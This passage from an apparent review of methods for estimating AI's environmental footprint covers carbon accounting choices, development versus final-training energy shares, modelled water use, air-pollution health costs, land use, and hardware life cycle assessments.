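| Carbon intensity | g CO2e per kWh | Electricity | With hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| French grid, as in the BLOOM study | 57 | 0.014 g | 0.024 g |
| Google's 2024 average, market-based | 94 | 0.023 g | 0.033 g |
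| Google's 2024 average, location-based | 345 | 0.083 g | 0.093 g |

Google published the market-based result, rounded to 0.03 g. The location-based result is almost three times as high. Both are valid, but only the market-based method credits Google for the clean electricity it buys. Hardware accounts for 30% of the market-based total and 11% of the location-based one.

The choice between market-based and location-based accounting also affects Google's reported progress. Emissions from electricity per prompt fell by a factor of 47 in a year under the market-based method. Google's location-based carbon intensity fell only from 366 to 345 g per kWh between 2023 and 2024, so the factor would be about 35 under the location-based method.

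The choice of grid can reverse a comparison between models. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, reports emissions of 27 tonnes for training BLOOM on the French grid and 82 tonnes for training OPT, an earlier Meta model, on a grid with four times the carbon intensity. To compare the models themselves, the paper applies the US average of 385 g per kWh to both. This gives about 182 tonnes for BLOOM and about 137 for OPT, because BLOOM took more energy to train.

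## Estimates for data preparation, experiments and fine-tuning

Preparing data, running experiments and fine-tuning all use electricity, which developers could log with the same tools they use for the final training run. Few do, and what they leave out can be larger than what they report. In an unusually complete account of the Olmo 3 language models, the final training runs caused only 15% of the project's carbon emissions.

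### Experiments behind the OLMo models

Before training a large model, developers run many trials to choose its design, data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) added up the environmental impact of 813 such runs for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. To their knowledge, nobody had published such figures for a large language model before.

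| | Development | Final training | Development's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 459 MWh | 913 MWh | 33% |
| Carbon | 159 t CO2e | 312 t CO2e | 34% |
| Water | 843 m³ | 1,921 m³ | 30% |

The team recorded GPU power on one server throughout each run and scaled it up to all the servers. They added the data centre's overhead but not the power used by CPUs and memory, so the energy figures are lower limits. The omission should affect both columns about equally, so the shares should hardly change.

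The carbon and water shares differ from the energy share because the runs took place on different grids. Power stations consume 3.10 litres of water per kWh for the Iowa cluster, which trained the largest model, and 1.29 litres for the one in Texas. The paper counts one final run of 149 MWh, on a supercomputer powered by hydroelectricity, as zero for carbon and water, although it also names hydroelectric plants as a cause of evaporation.

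Development's share was much higher for the next generation, Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours spent on training and experiments, or 82%, and 81% of the GPU energy (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). As a share of the total, development rose from a third to about four fifths. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the paper that reports these figures, gives the earlier share as about 50% of the total, but the 50% in the earlier paper was relative to final training.

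Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of training stages, each with its own trials. This can explain only part of the rise, because trials made up 68.5% of GPU-hours even in pre-training, the first and largest stage. They made up more than 90% in every later stage.

The full account for Olmo 3 also includes synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models:

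| Part of the project | CO2e | Share of CO2e | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 t | 15% | 2,512 m³ |
| Development | 2,757 t | 65% | 10,714 m³ |
| Synthetic data | 675 t | 16% | 2,621 m³ |
| Making the hardware | 172 t | 4% | 40 m³ |

### Spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies

Commercial developers rarely publish such logs, but some of their spending is known. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI used press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors. The figures for 2024 were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the total to $2 billion for research and $5 billion for all research and development (R&D), including training.

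It then estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million. That leaves some $4.5 billion, or two thirds of all compute spending, for other R&D.

The inputs are uncertain, but the conclusion that final runs were a minority of the R&D total holds up well. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Even with the highest value of each, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, a quarter of the total. "Experiments" is a loose label for the remainder, which also includes synthetic data and basic research.

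Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the estimate for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and excluding that model's family lowers it to 12.2%.

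All of these are shares of spending. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, and Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use GPUs less fully than final runs do. Experiments therefore probably account for a somewhat smaller share of energy than of spending. For Olmo 3, the shares of GPU-hours and energy differed by only about one percentage point.

### The 2019 architecture-search estimate

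*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gave the first widely quoted figure for experimentation, estimating that Google's Evolved Transformer search emitted 284 tonnes of CO2e. Google later put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, based on its own records. Most of the error came from converting the search's 979 million training steps to GPU time as if each step had trained a full-size model. At that model's speed of 84 hours per 300,000 steps on eight GPUs, the search would have taken 274,120 hours.

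*Primer* (2021) describes another architecture search. It adjusted the corrected figure of 3.2 tonnes for that search's computing time and electricity, and reported about 2.1 tonnes.

Journalists turned the 284 tonnes into the claim that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. Of the 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues read in 2025, nine still repeated it. By then some models had far exceeded the 284 tonnes, which were for a search rather than training. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes, 40 times as much, for training its Llama 3 family.

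Many models can also use the result of one search. Patterson and colleagues calculated in 2021 that using the Evolved Transformer design cut emissions from training one later model by 48.5 tonnes, 15 times the emissions of the search. Assigning all of the search's emissions to the first model that used the design would therefore overstate that model's footprint.

The 2019 paper also contains a more reliable figure, from the logs of Strubell and colleagues' own project. Developing a program that analyses sentence structure took 4,789 jobs and 239,942 GPU-hours over 172 days, while training it once took 120 GPU-hours. The project emitted an estimated 36 tonnes of CO2e, compared with 18 kg for one training run.

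### The factor of 40 for recommender systems

Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Green Recommender Systems*, estimated the energy behind a typical paper on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They read 79 papers from the 2013 and 2023 editions of the field's main conference and rebuilt typical experiments. With a metered plug, they found that training and testing one model on one dataset used 0.45 kWh on average. A typical 2023 paper compares seven models on three datasets and tries 16 settings for each:

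7 × 3 × 16 × 0.45 kWh = 151.2 kWh

This covers the experiments only if everything works the first time. It leaves out prototypes, test runs, data preparation, debugging and repeats. To include them, the team asked the authors of three recommender-system software libraries, along with some practitioners, how many times more energy a whole paper takes. The median answer was 40:

151.2 kWh × 40 = 6,048 kWh

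At the world average of 481 g CO2e per kWh, this makes 2,909 kg for each paper. (The paper's introduction gives 3,297 kg instead.)

The measurements are much more reliable than the interviews. Repeated measurements varied by only 3.5% on average, but 39 of every 40 kWh in the final figure come from the interviews. Wegmeth and colleagues don't report how many people they asked or how much the answers varied, and they had no project logs to check the answers against. A median answer of 10 would have given 1,512 kWh, and a median of 100 would have given 15,120 kWh. The same uncertainty affects their total of 782.5 tonnes for the conference, which also assumes that all 269 submissions were typical.

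Logs from two other projects suggest that a factor of 40 is at least possible. In the chest radiograph project described earlier, all the work on the main type of GPU took about six times as long as the central runs. Strubell and colleagues estimated that tuning their program for a new dataset takes 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, and their whole project used 83 times that. Because the factors range from six to 83, readers can learn little about any one paper from an average for the field.

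In 2021, Patterson and colleagues hoped that researchers might find rules of thumb for estimating a project's whole footprint from its final run. The ratios so far are too varied for that:

| Project | Measured in | Other work for each unit of final work |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo models | Energy | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | Money | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 4.6 |
| Z.ai | Money | 7.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Money | 9.4 |
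| Typical recommender paper | Energy, from interviews | 39 |
| Sentence-analysis program | GPU-hours | 2,000 |

Part of the variation comes from the size of the final run. Researchers can repeat a run of 120 GPU-hours thousands of times, but not a run of a million GPU-hours.

### Crawling, storage, filtering and synthetic data

Each part of dataset creation needs its own records. For crawling, developers would have to log how long the machines that download web pages run and how much data they transfer. For storage, they would need the number of terabytes, how long the data is kept, the number of copies and the power the drives use per terabyte. Filtering and synthetic data generation are easier to log because they are ordinary computing jobs, often run on GPUs, that a tracker can record.

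*From Cradle to Cloud* recommends much the same records, and gives the image collections LAION-5B and DataComp as examples of projects that lack them. Their creators crawled and stored enormous amounts of data and filtered it repeatedly with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. They described the size of the data and the quality of the resulting models, but not the energy used. Even if they had reported it, anyone estimating one model's share would have to divide the energy among all the models trained on the same collection.

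Olmo 3 reports that its developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer for synthetic data, to write training examples and remove questions that were too easy for the model. At 675 tonnes of CO2e, this work appears to have emitted slightly more than all the final training runs (647 tonnes).

The 4% difference is too small to trust, because Morrison and colleagues assumed a constant 200 watts for each processor on Frontier. The 675 tonnes can also be reproduced from the hours only by using the Texas cluster's factors for server overhead, cooling and electricity, although Frontier is in Tennessee. The estimate is good evidence that generating synthetic data can be a major source of emissions, but not that it emits more than final training.

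Some data work is also counted under other stages. The Olmo 3 team spent 2.5 million GPU-hours, 30% of the total for training and experiments, on testing data mixtures and on mid-training (a further round of training on selected data). Nearly all of this was trial work, so the team counts it as development, even though much of it served to choose the data.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

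Developers adapt a pre-trained model in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on sample answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, and training favours those that pass a check.

Fine-tuning alone usually uses much less energy than pre-training. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, gives rough estimates of 430.8 MWh for pre-training and 10.8 MWh for fine-tuning, or 2.5% as much. Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error, added 49.8 tonnes of CO2e during pre-training, compared with 4.2 tonnes for fine-tuning.

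Reinforcement learning can use much more energy. Olmo 3 comes in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which reasons at length first. The 32-billion-parameter versions used the following energy after pre-training, including servers and cooling:

| Step | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning shared by both | 24,864 kWh | 24,864 kWh |
| Further supervised fine-tuning | None | 875 kWh |
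| Preference optimisation | 499 kWh | 441 kWh |
| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 85,817 kWh | 3,575 kWh |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 12,148 kWh | 768 kWh |

Morrison and colleagues report that the reasoning model took 17 times as much energy to adapt, excluding the shared step. Including that step lowers the ratio to four. For the 7-billion-parameter versions, the ratio is only 1.8 even without the shared step. The largest figure in the table is less certain than the others because it was calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by the usual overheads and a constant power of 600 watts, which the paper describes as an estimate.

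Across both model sizes, these adaptation steps accounted for about 7% of the energy used in the final runs, but 21% of the GPU-hours when experiments are included. A report covering only final runs would therefore greatly understate the importance of post-training.

Most fine-tuning is on a far smaller scale. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, fine-tuning 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters took an estimated 0.07 to 2.75 kWh each. One model with 8 billion parameters used nearly twice as much energy as another of the same size. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026) measured fine-tuning on three families of GPU, using a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The number of training steps explained 85% to 91% of the variation in energy, and model size explained much less. These percentages apply only to the model sizes and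 step counts the study compared.

Papers that are not about environmental impact sometimes include such estimates too. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports 61.6 kWh for 88 hours on one H100. This estimate is based on the GPU's maximum power, excludes cooling and the rest of the server, and counts only completed runs.

*From Cradle to Cloud* suggests that fine-tuning by many users could use more energy in total than pre-training. If each fine-tuning run uses 2.75 kWh, about 157,000 runs would match the energy used to pre-train K2. That many runs is conceivable for a popular model, but nobody can check without knowing how often people fine-tune each model.

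The review found that none of its 61 works treated post-training as a separate stage. The K2 report gave a separate figure for fine-tuning in January 2025, within the review's period, but it is a report on a model, not a study of AI's footprint. The detailed breakdown for Olmo 3 appeared in 2026, after that period ended. The review's finding therefore fairly described research on AI's footprint up to 2025, but it is now out of date.

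Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Both can reduce the energy used per request, but *From Cradle to Cloud* found that papers almost never report the energy spent on making the smaller model. Without that figure, readers can't tell how many requests the model must answer before it saves energy overall. If distillation took 1,000 kWh and saved 0.1 Wh per request, for example, it would take 10 million requests to save as much energy as distillation used.

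## Modelled estimates of water use, air pollution and land use

Researchers estimate the water use, air pollution and land use of an AI job, such as a training run, by multiplying the electricity it used by factors from company reports, government statistics and earlier studies. They model these burdens because energy logs alone reveal little about them and direct measurements are scarce. Data centre operators can meter their cooling water but rarely publish readings for a single model, and nobody meters one job's share of a power station's soot or land use. Any error in the electricity figure carries over into the estimate, and each factor introduces further error.

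### The water formula

The best-known method for water comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. They distinguish the water that data centres evaporate on site for cooling, the water that power stations consume to generate electricity, and the water that factories use to make chips and servers. The first two together are operational water:

water (litres) = computing energy (kWh) × (WUE + PUE × power-station water per kWh)

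Only the power-station part is multiplied by PUE, because power stations also supply the electricity for cooling and other services. With a WUE of 0.5 litres per kWh, a PUE of 1.2 and 3 litres per kWh at the power station, each kWh of computing consumes 4.1 litres of water.

On-site water consumption depends on the cooling system and the weather. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and Li and colleagues give a range of 1 to 9 litres per kWh for data centres. Some data centres blow in outside air instead and need water only when the air is too hot or too dry. Dry coolers use no water on site, but they usually need more electricity, which can raise water consumption at the power station.

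The method spreads the water used to make a server over the server's working life, but Li and colleagues leave manufacturing water out of their results because manufacturers publish little data. They suspect it is large, since Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain. But Apple sells phones and computers that other people run, so its percentage is a poor guide to the share for a GPU in constant use. In the Olmo 3 account described earlier, making the hardware took less than 1% of the water.

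### GPT-3 in Texas and Washington

Li and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-3. OpenAI trained the model in Microsoft's data centres but has not said which ones, so the team calculated a result for each of Microsoft's locations. Two of them show the spread:

| | Texas | Washington | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing energy | 1,287,000 kWh | 1,287,000 kWh | Estimate by Patterson and colleagues |
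| WUE | 0.25 L/kWh | 0.95 L/kWh | Microsoft's annual average for the location |
| PUE | 1.28 | 1.15 | Microsoft's annual average for the location |
| Power-station water | 1.287 L/kWh | 9.501 L/kWh | Regional average |
| On-site water | 0.3 million L | 1.2 million L | Calculated |
| Water at power stations | 2.1 million L | 14.1 million L | Calculated |
| Total | 2.4 million L | 15.3 million L | Calculated |

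The same training run would have consumed six times as much water in Washington as in Texas. Based on Microsoft's US averages, it would have consumed about 700,000 litres on site and 4.7 million litres at power stations.

The widely cited figure of 700,000 litres of water for training GPT-3 was estimated rather than measured. Li and colleagues multiplied the estimated training energy by an average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, which Microsoft published well after the training. They write only that training GPT-3 "can" evaporate this much water.

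The estimate for water used at power stations is larger and less certain. Li and colleagues used a US average of 3.14 litres per kWh from the World Resources Institute, while a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives 4.35. The higher value would raise the total for GPT-3 from 5.4 to 7.3 million litres.

Much of the disagreement about such factors concerns hydroelectricity. Washington gets most of its electricity from dams, and its factor in the table includes the extra evaporation from reservoirs, which other researchers leave out. The OLMo account counted water use as zero for a training run powered by hydroelectricity. At Washington's rate, that run would have added about 1,400 m³ to the 1,921 m³ reported for all final training.

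The same study is also the source of the claim that GPT-3 consumes a 500 ml bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. This includes water used by power stations and assumes 4 Wh per response. Li and colleagues based that value on OpenAI's rough figure of 0.4 kWh for generating 100 pages, then added energy for the rest of the server and for processing the prompt.

Papers can easily repeat such figures without saying what they cover. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026), which proposes a way to route AI requests according to local water stress, cites the 700,000 litres for training and the 500 ml bottle in the same sentence. It does not mention that only the bottle figure includes water used by power stations.

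In another widely quoted estimate, Li and colleagues found that AI worldwide could withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion m³ of water in 2027, about half of the UK's annual total. Power stations return most of the water they withdraw. The estimate for consumption is 0.38 to 0.60 billion m³, about a tenth as much.

### When low carbon means high water use

The formula's factors change from hour to hour. Cooling towers evaporate more water on hot afternoons, and the water used to generate electricity depends on which power stations are running. A developer who wants to cut carbon emissions might schedule training around midday, when solar power is most plentiful. Li and colleagues point out that cooling can use the most water at those hours, so a developer who wants to save water might prefer midnight.

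They also compared the carbon emissions and water consumption of electricity in Virginia over five days in April 2022. The correlation was only 0.06, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together. Carbon was no guide to water during those days, but this doesn't show that low-carbon hours generally use more water. Both series are modelled estimates, which the team calculated from the mix of fuels on the grid and a fixed factor for each fuel.

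### Google's five drops

Elsworth and colleagues estimated that the median Gemini text prompt consumed 0.26 ml of water, or about five drops. They multiplied the metered energy of the machines, excluding cooling and power conversion, by a water usage effectiveness of 1.15 litres per kWh. This figure is the previous year's average for the data centres that support Google's language models, so the estimate does not reflect where or when a machine answered the prompt.

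The figure leaves out water consumed at power stations. Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers behind *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information", according to PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. The blogger Andy Masley objected in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that The Verge's coverage would reinforce a belief that chatbots add significantly to a person's water footprint.

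Multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt by the US average of 3.14 litres of water per kWh gives about 0.75 ml, which brings Google's water figure to a total of 1 ml per prompt. On that estimate, Google left out about three quarters of the operational water, but the total is only about 20 drops.

Elsworth and colleagues exclude the internet connection and users' devices because Google's general rule is to count what is under its "operational control". They give no separate reason for excluding water used at power stations. The rule does not explain this exclusion well, because Google does not control the power stations that supply the grid, yet it counts their carbon emissions.

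The omission matters more when Google compares its figure with other estimates. Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's 0.26 ml as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 ml. The 45 ml figure comes from Mistral's life cycle assessment of a 400-token response. The 50 ml figure comes from Li and colleagues and includes water used by power stations. Their US average for on-site water alone is 2.2 ml per response, which is about eight times Google's figure, whereas 50 ml is almost 200 times. Most of the remaining gap comes from energy, since Li and colleagues assumed 4 Wh per response for an older model.

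OpenAI's Sam Altman has put the water use of an average ChatGPT prompt at about 0.3 ml, without saying what this covers. His figure for electricity is 0.34 Wh per prompt, which works out to just under 1 litre of water per kWh. That would be normal for on-site cooling but is too low to include the water used by power stations on the average US grid.

A company can also improve its on-site figure by moving water consumption elsewhere. Google plans to use air cooling in new data centres in water-stressed areas and expects its WUE there to approach zero. This should help the local water supply, but if air cooling uses more electricity, Google's metric will not include the extra water that power stations consume.

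### Litres in dry and wet places

Some researchers multiply each litre of water used by a factor for local scarcity, as the European Commission's method does. Without this factor, a litre evaporated in a rainy river basin, which makes little difference to anyone downstream, counts the same as a litre evaporated in a dry basin, which may come from an aquifer that farms and towns are already draining.

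Weighting water use by location could change how Microsoft's sites rank. Li and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 would have consumed 15.3 million litres of water in Washington and 9.6 million in Arizona. Arizona would rank worse if a litre there counted for more than 1.6 times as much as a litre in Washington. Applying the weights properly is harder than this, because a data centre's electricity may come from power stations in another river basin, and water that evaporates there needs the weight for that place.

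Farid and colleagues cite an assessment of US data centres in which weighting water consumption by scarcity made a large difference. On-site cooling accounted for about a quarter of the water consumed in 2018, but on-site water made up more than 40% of the weighted total. The West and Southwest had about 20% of the servers and around 70% of the weighted footprint.

The choice of weights can also create most of a result. In their own study, Farid and colleagues report that the stress-adjusted water for a request varied 11.8-fold between data centres. They measured GPU power twice during each request, assumed 1.8 litres per kWh at every location and simulated the locations. They then used the World Resources Institute's water stress score, which runs from 0 to 5:

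weight = 1 + 2 × water stress score

The weight can therefore vary from 1 to 11, which accounts for nearly all of the 11.8-fold spread. The 2 in the formula is an assumption. Replacing it with 1 would limit the weight to between 1 and 6 and roughly halve the spread without changing the amount of water.

### From power plants to health costs

Burning fuel for electricity releases fine particles, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which can travel hundreds of miles and cause asthma, heart disease and early death. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated the resulting health costs for US data centres. They used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and their calculation has six steps:

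| Step | What goes into it | Type of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Electricity use | 176 TWh for US data centres in 2023, divided among 14 grid regions | National estimate and state shares |
| 2. Power plant emissions | Data centres' share of a region's electricity, applied to the emissions of all its plants | Regional average |
| 3. Backup generator emissions | 10% of the amount that permits allow in Virginia, scaled to other states by electricity use | Assumption |
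| 4. Spread through the air | A table linking emissions at each source to pollution in each county | Simplified model |
| 5. Illness and death | For example, 0.6% to 1.1% more deaths for each extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre | Epidemiological studies |
| 6. Cost | A dollar value for each death and illness | EPA valuation |

The estimate for 2023 was about 430 early deaths and $6.7 billion in health costs, equal to 44% of the data centres' electricity bill. Power plants accounted for 92% of the cost and backup generators for the rest. By 2028, the cost could reach $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion, depending on how fast data centres grow. These totals are for all data centres, not only AI.

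Han and colleagues give a range of $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion for 2023, but this range reflects only the two sets of health-response functions in COBRA. Other uncertainties could matter as much. The emissions data come from an EPA projection that includes regulations only up to May 2018. The method also assumes that data centres draw on a region's average mix of power plants. If new demand keeps an old coal plant open, the additional harm could be much greater than estimated.

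The assumption that backup generators emit 10% of their permitted amounts has some support. Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% in 2023, mainly during tests and maintenance, and some in Quincy, Washington, have emitted 3% to 12%. But a long power cut could push emissions much higher. If all of Virginia's generators emitted as much as their permits allow, their annual health cost would rise from $220–300 million to $2.2–3.0 billion.

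Carbon emissions were a poor guide to health costs. The harm from fine particles depends on how many people live downwind, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. The correlation between carbon emissions and health costs per kWh was 0.34 across the 14 regions and negative across one technology company's US data centres.

Han and colleagues then simulated moving that company's computing between its data centres. Minimising carbon emissions reduced them by 7% but raised health costs by 3%. Minimising health costs reduced them by 26% and left carbon emissions almost unchanged. The simulation used a simpler measure of health costs that counts only deaths, and it let each data centre use up to 50% more electricity than before, so real savings might be smaller.

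The totals leave out chip making for lack of data, but the paper estimates that a chip factory in Chandler, Arizona, causes $26–39 million in health costs a year through its own emissions and its electricity use. The same factory at a planned site in Ohio would cause an estimated $94–156 million a year.

Comparisons by weight of pollutant don't account for these differences. Luccioni and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Han's team that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 produces as much air pollution as driving more than 10,000 round trips between Los Angeles and New York. Cars emit at street level and power plants through tall chimneys, so the same weight of pollutant can do different amounts of harm.

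### Gas turbines at Colossus 2

Han and colleagues did not model gas-fired plants built at data centres, which they considered still uncommon. But Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* that US gas capacity in development to power data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW.

Researchers have rarely measured pollution near AI data centres, but one group did so around the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. They used satellite readings to compare nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 km of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 km away, and then compared 2026 with the same days and hours of the previous two years. From April to July, the difference between the two areas grew by an amount equal to about half the earlier average level near the site. None of the 655 other urban locations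 they checked had such an unusual increase.

The evidence that the turbines caused the increase is strong. Pollution rose as the operator added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two thirds of them across the state line in Tennessee. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 km from the turbines.

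The satellites measured pollution, not deaths. For the health estimate, Qiang and colleagues started from a list of the turbines, emission factors for each model and the share of time they ran. This gave 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, within the 181 to 309 kg implied by later gas deliveries. They then used air quality models to estimate the number of early deaths:

| Method | Early deaths a year |
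|---|---|
| Main model (InMAP), with exhaust rising from the turbines | 4.4 |
| Main model, with emissions at ground level | 5.4 |
| Second model (AP4), with emissions at ground level | 6.0 |
| Main model, with a newer study of how particles affect death rates | 8.5 |

Changing only the health study almost doubles the estimate. All four figures also leave out ozone, particles that the turbines emit directly, and the effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma.

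A regional average can mislead when a data centre uses on-site turbines. The turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a treatment that removes nitrogen oxides (NOx) from exhaust, emitted about 0.46 kg of NOx per MWh, whereas additional electricity from the regional grid would have caused 0.18 kg. Turbines with the treatment emitted 0.04 kg. Two data centres with identical electricity use and similar on-site turbines could therefore differ in NOx emissions by a factor of more than ten.

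### Land use and biodiversity

In June 2026, the United Nations University published one of the few estimates of AI's land use. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara et al., 2026) calculates the carbon, water and land footprints of the electricity that data centres use. The land footprint is the area taken up by energy infrastructure, reservoirs and fuel extraction, excluding the data centres themselves and the mines that supply chip makers.

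| | All data centres, 2025 | AI only, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI only, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 93 TWh | 945 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Carbon | 189 million t | 40 million t | 399 million t | 158 million t |
| Water | 4.5 trillion L | 0.9 trillion L | 9.3 trillion L | 3.7 trillion L |
| Land | 6,900 km² | 1,400 km² | 14,500 km² | 5,700 km² |

All of these figures are modelled. The electricity use is an estimate for 2025 and a projection for 2030, and AI's share is assumed to double from 20% to 40%. The other three rows are the electricity use multiplied by global averages of roughly 0.42 kg of CO2e, 10 litres of water and 150 cm² of land per kWh. The water and land totals therefore reflect nothing about data centres except their electricity use.

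The water and land totals are probably too high because they use global averages. Aczel and colleagues report that nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, where electricity takes much less water and land than average. The US is in a group of countries and territories whose water footprints per kWh are 43% to 66% below the global average. If half of the electricity came from the US grid and the rest had an average footprint, the water total would fall by about a fifth to a third.

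The water total also covers only water used in power generation, while Google's figure covers only on-site cooling, so the two estimates don't overlap.

The comparisons between energy sources and countries are more informative than the totals. Switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72% on average but uses more than 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land. In Brazil, which relies heavily on hydroelectricity, the carbon footprint of a kWh is 77% below the global average, while its water and land footprints are nearly three times the average. Britain's electricity uses more than four times the average amount of land. The country figures are national averages, so they don't apply to a data centre with its own power plant.

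The largest estimates have already been repeated with misleading or incorrect descriptions. The UN announcement, *UN Scientists* (UNRIC, 2026), attributes the 14,500 km² to "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence", which readers could easily take to mean AI alone. Farid and colleagues attribute the 399 million tonnes of CO2e to "AI technologies", although AI accounts for only 158 million of those tonnes in the UN University's projection.

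An area in square kilometres also does not show how long the land is used or what was there before. A wind farm on pasture and a reservoir that floods a forest can cover the same area. Estimating the effect on biodiversity would require knowing where the land is, which species live there and how many of them can survive the change.

Research on AI and biodiversity also covers more than the land used to supply AI's electricity. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) include harm to biodiversity among the risks that arise mainly from how society uses AI. They describe the size of such risks as uncertain and offer a framework for analysing them, based on a literature review and six interviews. Two of the interviews, for a case study on agriculture and biodiversity, serve as illustrations rather than evidence of how common the harm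 is.

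## Life cycle assessments of hardware and data centres

Figures for materials, toxicity and disposal come from life cycle assessments of the equipment, because measurements of electricity use don't cover them. Very few such assessments exist. Falk and colleagues compared their assessment of NVIDIA's A100 GPU with 13 earlier studies of AI's footprint. Only three of the 13 reported more than one type of environmental impact, and none reported more than five. Google and NVIDIA have the best access to manufacturing data, but their assessments cover only greenhouse gases.

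### Google's chips

Schneider and colleagues, all at Google, assessed five versions of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the chip that Google designs for AI. They knew details that outsiders have to guess, such as the size of each chip and the share of chips that leave the factory in working order. They fed these details into a model of a chip factory from the research centre imec, measured the power use of machines in service, and assumed that each machine runs for six years. These are the results for one chip, including its share of the host computer:

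| Chip | Making and shipping | Building | Electricity, market-based | Electricity, location-based | Compute carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 327 kg | 59 kg | 1,166 kg | 3,137 kg | 460 g |
| v5e (2023) | 344 kg | 59 kg | 1,154 kg | 3,104 kg | 398 g |
| v6e (2024) | 583 kg | 109 kg | 2,141 kg | 5,759 kg | 156 g |
| v4 (2020) | 576 kg | 117 kg | 2,301 kg | 6,187 kg | 342 g |
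| v5p (2023) | 884 kg | 218 kg | 4,288 kg | 11,532 kg | 283 g |

Embodied emissions (the first two columns) make up 20% to 26% of the market-based total and 9% to 11% of the location-based total. These shares also depend on the assumed six-year lifetime. If a v6e chip lasted only three years, the embodied share of its market-based emissions would rise from 24% to about 37%. Cleaner electricity would also raise the embodied share. Schneider and colleagues estimate that if carbon-free sources supplied 90% of each data centre's electricity, matched hour by hour, running a v6e would cause only about 40% of its emissions.

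The last column gives market-based emissions per 10¹⁸ calculations, which allows a quick estimate for any model whose training compute is known. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations, or 314,000 × 10¹⁸, so training it on v4 chips would emit 314,000 × 342 g, or about 107 tonnes, of which about 25 tonnes would be embodied.

Compute carbon intensity fell by two thirds between v4i and v6e because the newer chip does far more work. But making and running v6e emits more carbon, and its lifetime emissions are 83% higher. Memory is one of the main reasons for the increase. It accounts for an average of 38% of manufacturing emissions, and v6e's host computer has three times as much memory as v5e's.

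Making hardware accounted for about 32% of the emissions Google reported for 2023, compared with roughly 25% of a TPU's market-based lifetime emissions. The company-wide share is larger because Google's annual environmental report counts all of a machine's manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase. The report also covers consumer devices, so the two percentages are not interchangeable.

### Carbon estimates for a single GPU

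NVIDIA's cradle-to-gate figure for the HGX H100 board is about 1,312 kg CO2e. According to Falk and colleagues, memory accounts for 42% of this, other chips for 25% and cooling parts for 18%. Transport accounts for only 0.4%, because the figure excludes delivery. For Google's v5e machines, whose chips and circuit boards are flown across the ocean, transport accounts for 17% of the combined emissions from manufacturing and transport.

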